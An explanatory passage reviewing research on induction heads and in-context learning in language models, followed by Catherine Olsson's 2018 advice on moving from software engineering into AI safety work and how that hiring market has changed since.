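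Luger and colleagues note that their induction score, which also counts only exact matches, does not measure this looser behavior. Yin and Steinhardt, like Kapl and colleagues, selected heads by exact matching too, so both teams may have failed to remove some heads that behave this way. Still, the Claude examples are case studies, and the team did not remove the heads to see how much few-shot performance depended on them. Counting every head that finds and copies something relevant, instead of only those that meet the 2022 paper's definition, would also make the claim easier to defend but much less specific.

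Another possible defense is that large models have backups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from several models and measured how much of the benefit of repetition disappeared. The reduction ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2-large to 63.7%, so removing a few heads can badly understate what induction heads do. This objection is weaker against Yin and Steinhardt, who removed up to 20% of all heads.

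### Training models to copy less

Induction heads might also be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism of function-vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt conjectured. They examined seven Pythia models at several stages of training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads formed.

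The conjecture is about how the ability developed, so testing it requires changing the training itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing heads from a finished model shows only that the model needs them at that stage.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made such a change with a method they call Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Whenever a pair of neighboring tokens had already appeared in the same text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out of the loss, so the model still read that token but wasn't trained to predict it. This affected 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. They compared the resulting 1-billion-parameter model with an ordinary model of the same size.

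Hapax greatly reduced copying. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens scored 93.5%, so the reduction did not come from having fewer tokens to learn from.

The team then tested the models on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than extracting it from the prompt, such as naming a capital city. With five examples, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one may appear among the examples by chance. When the team excluded such examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model scored 22.1%. Both models acquired these abilities at similar points in training, and function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model.

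The in-context learning score, by contrast, jumped in the ordinary model, as in the 2022 paper, but got worse over training in the Hapax model. When Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only tokens that copying could not predict, the jump in the ordinary model disappeared. This is the strongest evidence against treating the phase change as the start of in-context learning in general. The jump seems mainly to reflect the model learning to copy, which helps so much because ordinary text is full of repetition.

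The experiment has limits. Accuracy was low on many tasks, and only 4.3% and 6.1% on word translation. The main comparison used one training run per method, though two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Hapax weakened induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the random-sequence test, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads at some point put more than 80% of their attention on the right token, compared with one head in the Hapax model. The results show that few-shot learning can develop without the abrupt change, but not that it can develop without any induction heads.

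Some uses of context also appear much later in training than the phase change. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with prompts that defined endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. After seeing examples including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, the model had to form the word for many big wugs. The correct answer is "wug-or-nak," while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um." Six models clearly preferred the copied ending, eight preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. OLMo-2-7B chose the correct form more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens of training, hundreds of times as many as the 2022 models had seen by their phase change.

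Yang and colleagues also penalized a smaller model for using the heads that most favored the copied answer. Those heads nearly stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the correct word. Suppressing copying did not teach it to combine the two definitions, which it had not yet learned to do.

### When induction heads form

Later work has also shown that the timing in the 2022 paper, about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, is not a constant of language models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B, the number of texts a model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size C, the length of each text in tokens. They found that induction heads begin to form after about N tokens, where

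N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

When the batch size doubles, the model trains on about 55% more tokens before induction heads form, but needs about 23% fewer updates. Predicted and observed timing correlated closely (r = 0.986) across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, which is consistent with the 2022 paper, where induction heads formed at similar times in small and large models.

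The training text also has to contain enough repetition. Induction heads did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. In his 2022 comment, Lieberum had already suspected that the minimum context length depended on the data, because he had found that models easily learned induction on an artificial dataset with a context of just four tokens. The dataset also affects how long induction takes to develop. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models with about 1 billion parameters, the induction circuit formed at about 6 billion tokens on one collection of text, the Pile, and at 20 to 23 billion on another, DCLM.

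None of this explains why the change is abrupt. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives evidence against one possible cause, a burst of unusually helpful text. The researchers estimated which training samples did most to promote induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Influential samples from earlier or later stages also promoted the heads when the team inserted them into the period of rapid change, and the heads kept developing when the team masked 95% of the samples in that period. The researchers suggest that the model steadily accumulates what it needs and changes once it passes a threshold, but this doesn't explain why there is a threshold.

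## Olsson's advice on entering AI safety as an engineer

Olsson was advising software engineers on how to move into AI safety more than three years before the induction heads paper. The advice comes from the podcast episode that Wiblin and Harris published in November 2018 and from its companion guide, Olsson's *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). The other guest on the episode was Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. Both thought that a good software engineer could join a research team within months, without a PhD, by practicing the exact work the team does.

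### Choosing a problem

Olsson described "AI safety" as a community of people who like to use the phrase, rather than a single field. In 2018, some members were training agents to learn goals from human feedback. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, worked on decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose. Olsson's team at Google Brain studied adversarial examples. These jobs require very different skills, so Olsson wanted newcomers to ask first how they expected AI to develop and which problem would matter if it developed that way.

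When Ziegler said that OpenAI's safety team had seemed to have the most promising approach, Olsson asked, "Approach to what?" He replied that he expected AI systems to outperform people at many kinds of intellectual work, and that companies and others would have strong incentives to use them. He did not want them used this way before anyone knew how to specify what they should do. He had not devised a research program himself, but he thought a research engineer could compare the existing programs and join the best one, which is more realistic for a beginner than devising a new one.

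Engineers can also contribute more easily to some problems than others. Olsson borrowed the idea of a paradigm from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Researchers have a paradigm when they share questions and tools and agree on what counts as progress. Work on adversarial examples had one, so a competent engineer could start on new attacks and defenses at once, although Olsson thought its focus on small changes to images was starting to show weaknesses. Other problems had no agreed questions or methods. Olsson did not believe anyone knew how to reliably create a paradigm for such a problem, and adding engineers would not help.

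Olsson also advised against looking only at teams with "safety" in their name. Google Brain had no such team, but people at Google worked on interpretability, privacy and fairness. Olsson counted fairness as safety work because a system that treats people unfairly already conflicts with human values, and giving it more power would not fix that. Olsson thought people overlooked verification of neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network will behave within set limits.

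### Risks, and plans for reducing them

Olsson had gone to OpenAI partly for the pay and prestige of machine learning, and partly because friends were concerned about the long-term effects of AI. Working in the field made Olsson more worried. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that the dangers included surveillance, conflict between countries over AI systems that might only seem powerful, and existential catastrophe. Olsson gave no probabilities and was still working out which course humanity was likely to take.

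Many early arguments about AI risk were about a hypothetical autonomous agent pursuing a single goal. Olsson thought that people who worried about such agents and people who wanted AI to assist human thinking agreed more than they realized, since neither group wanted to build one. They had said much less about what to build instead.

Wiblin asked whether people who care about safety do some good just by working at an influential AI organization, even in unrelated jobs. Ziegler thought they did, because a safety team benefits from sympathetic colleagues, though he considered direct safety work significantly more valuable. Olsson replied that "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan." Someone might take such a job for the mentoring, or to rise to a position of influence, in which case Olsson hoped they would learn what leads organizations to make safe or unsafe decisions.

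### From a plan to an application

Olsson's guide describes two kinds of job. Some safety teams wanted software engineers, who needed no machine learning experience, for tasks such as building a website to collect training data from people. Engineers interested in these jobs might be ready to apply right away. Research engineers had to know how to implement and debug machine learning algorithms. Both kinds of job required a technical degree or comparable experience, programming skills good enough to pass a Google interview, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

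For an engineer who lacked machine learning experience, the steps were:

1. Learn the basics from an online course, or persuade a manager to allow time for them at work.
2. Write a concrete plan and show it to someone on the team you want to join. Olsson expected that person to say that half of it or more was unnecessary.
3. Read a few dozen important papers in one subfield and reimplement a few of its main algorithms. This takes at least 200 hours.
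4. Apply.

Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work, or 40 weeks at five hours a week. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that an occasional weekend would not be enough.

A person should be able to tell whether they have achieved each goal, so "implement DQN on Atari games" is a better goal than "learn reinforcement learning." (DQN is an algorithm that learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring.) Olsson had seen people set out to read a dozen books before trying anything.

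Ziegler recommended going straight to reimplementing papers. Olsson suggested taking a practical course first, since a beginner working from a paper may have no way to check their progress. Olsson had also learned more from published code than from papers, which often leave out details that the results depend on. Olsson went through the code line by line and worked out the reason for each choice.

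### Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler had a computer science degree from MIT and had researched how to prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford admitted him to a PhD in machine learning although he had almost no experience in it. He went on leave after two weeks, in part because he had a lot to catch up on and no research ideas that he thought would make a big difference. He then asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, what to study. Amodei sent him a list of about 50 papers on deep reinforcement learning.

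He and a housemate spent about six weeks on it full time. According to Olsson's guide, they read 20 to 30 papers, with about an hour and a half to read each one and half an hour to discuss it. That makes 40 to 60 hours, at most a quarter of six ordinary working weeks. They spent most of the remaining time implementing DQN with several refinements, as well as A2C, PPO and DDPG, three algorithms that more directly adjust how an agent chooses actions. Each algorithm took between two and ten days, with some overlap while experiments ran. They started with easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and moved on to Atari games.

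With PPO, they came close to matching the scores of OpenAI's published code. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris a single bug had cost them a week. A function in TensorFlow, the software library they were using, failed to pass the training signal back through one of its inputs, so a setting meant to keep the agent's choices varied did nothing. They realized this when they turned the setting all the way up and saw no change. They also found that small details in how OpenAI's code prepared the game images, such as converting them to grayscale, affected the score more than some of the bugs they had fixed.

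OpenAI and MIRI both offered Ziegler a job, and in May 2018 he became the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. He had prepared for the interviews for six weeks, but he already had a strong background in computer science, and he and his housemate worked 12 hours a day in some of those weeks. He said his knowledge was still shaky at the end and that he got through his interviews without a firm grasp of some of the basics. He expected most people to need longer.

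### Four kinds of skill, and when to do a PhD

Olsson thought that job titles were a poor guide to what a research team needs, and divided the work into four kinds of skill:

| Skill | Example |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | Building a dashboard where researchers can view their experiments |
| Machine learning implementation | Turning an idea for an algorithm into code and finding out why it fails |
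| Research direction | Choosing which problems and approaches to try next |
| Theory | Proving a limit on how well a system can learn from certain data |

A research engineer mostly does implementation, with some ordinary software engineering and some choosing of research directions. Research scientists tend to be stronger in the last two skills. Ziegler estimated that about 75% of a machine learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's. Olsson added that teams also needed technically able managers, and that a shortage of mentors was holding back the Google Brain team.

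Olsson's own PhD was solitary and slow, and had no goal beyond curiosity. Olsson compared academia to a hackerspace, a shared workshop that is useful to people who arrive with a project in mind. Olsson thought a PhD makes sense for someone who has a question to pursue or needs years of close work with an excellent researcher, but that a residency at a company is better for someone who needs only a year of mentoring. Olsson also suggested doing something else between college and a PhD, because PhD students, unlike college students, have to find their own tasks.

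The PhD need not be about safety. Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, had done his in theoretical computer science. Ziegler said that it is hard to learn general research skills while working in a field without settled methods.

### How much two careers can show

Ziegler and Olsson were on the podcast because this route had worked for them. Wiblin raised this selection problem and asked about everyone who had tried the same strategy. Neither guest had figures, and Ziegler doubted that many people had attempted what he did. The guide's 200-hour minimum also draws on other people's experiences, but the guide doesn't give the number of people or how many of them found jobs.

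Olsson attributed a lot to luck, saying OpenAI would not have been hiring so rapidly in a different year. Both guests had studied at MIT, had done research, and could contact someone senior at OpenAI. These advantages may explain their success just as well as the method does.

They mentioned a couple of smart people who were good software engineers but, after trials with OpenAI's safety team, decided that machine learning was too much of a pain. One of them went to work for MIRI. Olsson most often saw people fail because they had no specific job in mind, so they read a lot without becoming ready for any particular role. Her explanation is plausible, but she had not compared these people with others who made clear plans and still failed.

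Ziegler thought that trying to reproduce a paper for a few days would show people whether they could stand the work. Olsson warned against treating this as a test of ability, because an engineer at OpenAI had needed a month to debug one algorithm.

In an interview, Olsson went "out on a limb" and said most software developers could make the move, with time and money as the main obstacles. This was a guess about ability, not about how many jobs there would be. Developers who get jobs also might not make AI safer. Olsson said that their own technical work had not yet had much impact, and thought it was fine to spend time learning before trying to be useful.

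### Hiring since 2018

According to a note added to Olsson's guide in February 2022, the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and engineers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. 80,000 Hours still lists the guide, but the job market has changed a lot since then.

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS, a nonprofit that runs research fellowships in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said there were many talented junior applicants but too few senior people to supervise them, the same shortage of mentors that Olsson had seen at Google Brain. Organizations therefore preferred people who could work with little supervision. Employers gave more weight to an applicant's having worked directly with someone they trusted than to interviews or publications, and reimplementing algorithms at home does not provide that experience.

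AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. The people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when generated code is poorly designed. Junior engineers often accept it and build something that others have to rewrite. The organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with good judgment about what to research.

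In Olsson's terms, the value is moving from implementation toward research direction. The guide's claim that applicants don't need to do original research is therefore less reliable now. A reimplemented algorithm is also weaker evidence of skill when an AI agent could have written it, although the debugging practice may still help an engineer check an agent's work.

These are impressions and forecasts from a small group, and MATS itself trains junior researchers. Its interviewees still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research program, which is close to what Ziegler did in 2018. Jobs putting safety methods into a company's products required years of software experience, but companies mostly filled them from their own staff. So an experienced engineer who follows Olsson's advice today is probably better placed than a recent graduate like Ziegler.

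Fellowships now provide much of what Ziegler had to arrange for himself. MATS (2026) offered its autumn fellows ten weeks of mentoring from researchers at companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, $5,000 a month, a computing budget and housing. For a fellowship starting in January 2027, Anthropic required strong Python programming but not a PhD, publications or machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

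Getting in is harder than these requirements suggest. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a cohort at about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors. One rejected applicant, yeedrag (2025), reported in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours on the MATS application, including a coding assessment and a work test, and had heard that 8% of applicants got in. But *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) is by an applicant who had no machine learning experience to list and won a place with mentors from OpenAI's safety team. Like Ziegler's story, this shows that the route exists but is little evidence of the odds. A 2025 survey of former fellows can't establish those odds either, since MATS warns that its 123 respondents were disproportionately successful.

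The speed of the route and the openings for generalists were the parts of the advice that depended most on conditions in 2018. OpenAI's safety team had about six people and was hiring as quickly as it could find good candidates. Ziegler's choice of deep reinforcement learning also suited that team then. Olsson's more general advice, to ask a team what it needs and then practice that, has held up better because what a team needs can change with the job.

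Funding is another condition that can change quickly. In spring 2026, a poster on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that Anthropic was about to go public and that its newly rich staff would give billions of dollars to AI safety. The user catherio, who works at Anthropic, objected that preparing for a public offering made one more likely but did not confirm it, and the poster added a correction. Catherio is almost certainly Olsson, since the user signs as Catherine and mentions working on Open Philanthropy's technical AI program in *All of catherio's Comments + Replies*. On June 1, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a listing that could come as soon as that fall.

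### Whether to work at a leading AI company

Several of the jobs in Olsson's guide were at companies trying to build more powerful AI. The interview covered whether a person could do good there in a job unrelated to safety, but only briefly covered whether they might do harm. The guide now links to a warning about this risk.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* sets out the objection that an employee may help create or speed up systems that could cause extreme harm, and that the pay and social pressure may make it harder to think clearly about the risk. The objection also applies to safety work, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it easier to sell. In the discussion of Anthropic's public offering, another commenter argued that safety researchers funded by AI companies or their staff reassure the public while the companies race ahead.

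80,000 Hours says that whether to work at a frontier AI company depends on the role. It thinks some jobs there could greatly reduce the risks from AI and are the best option available for some people, while others may be extremely harmful. It also considers these companies among the best places to gain experience in AI. Koehler (2024) explains in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that 80,000 Hours revised its 2023 review in May 2024 because events in between had made it more concerned.

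The disagreement is about whether a given person's work reduces risk more than it speeds up development, and neither side has a way to measure that. The reply is weakest for people who join a company for experience and hope to move to safety later, which the guide suggests for those who can't find a safety job at first. They contribute to the company's progress immediately, but the benefit comes only if they later move to safety, which they may never do.
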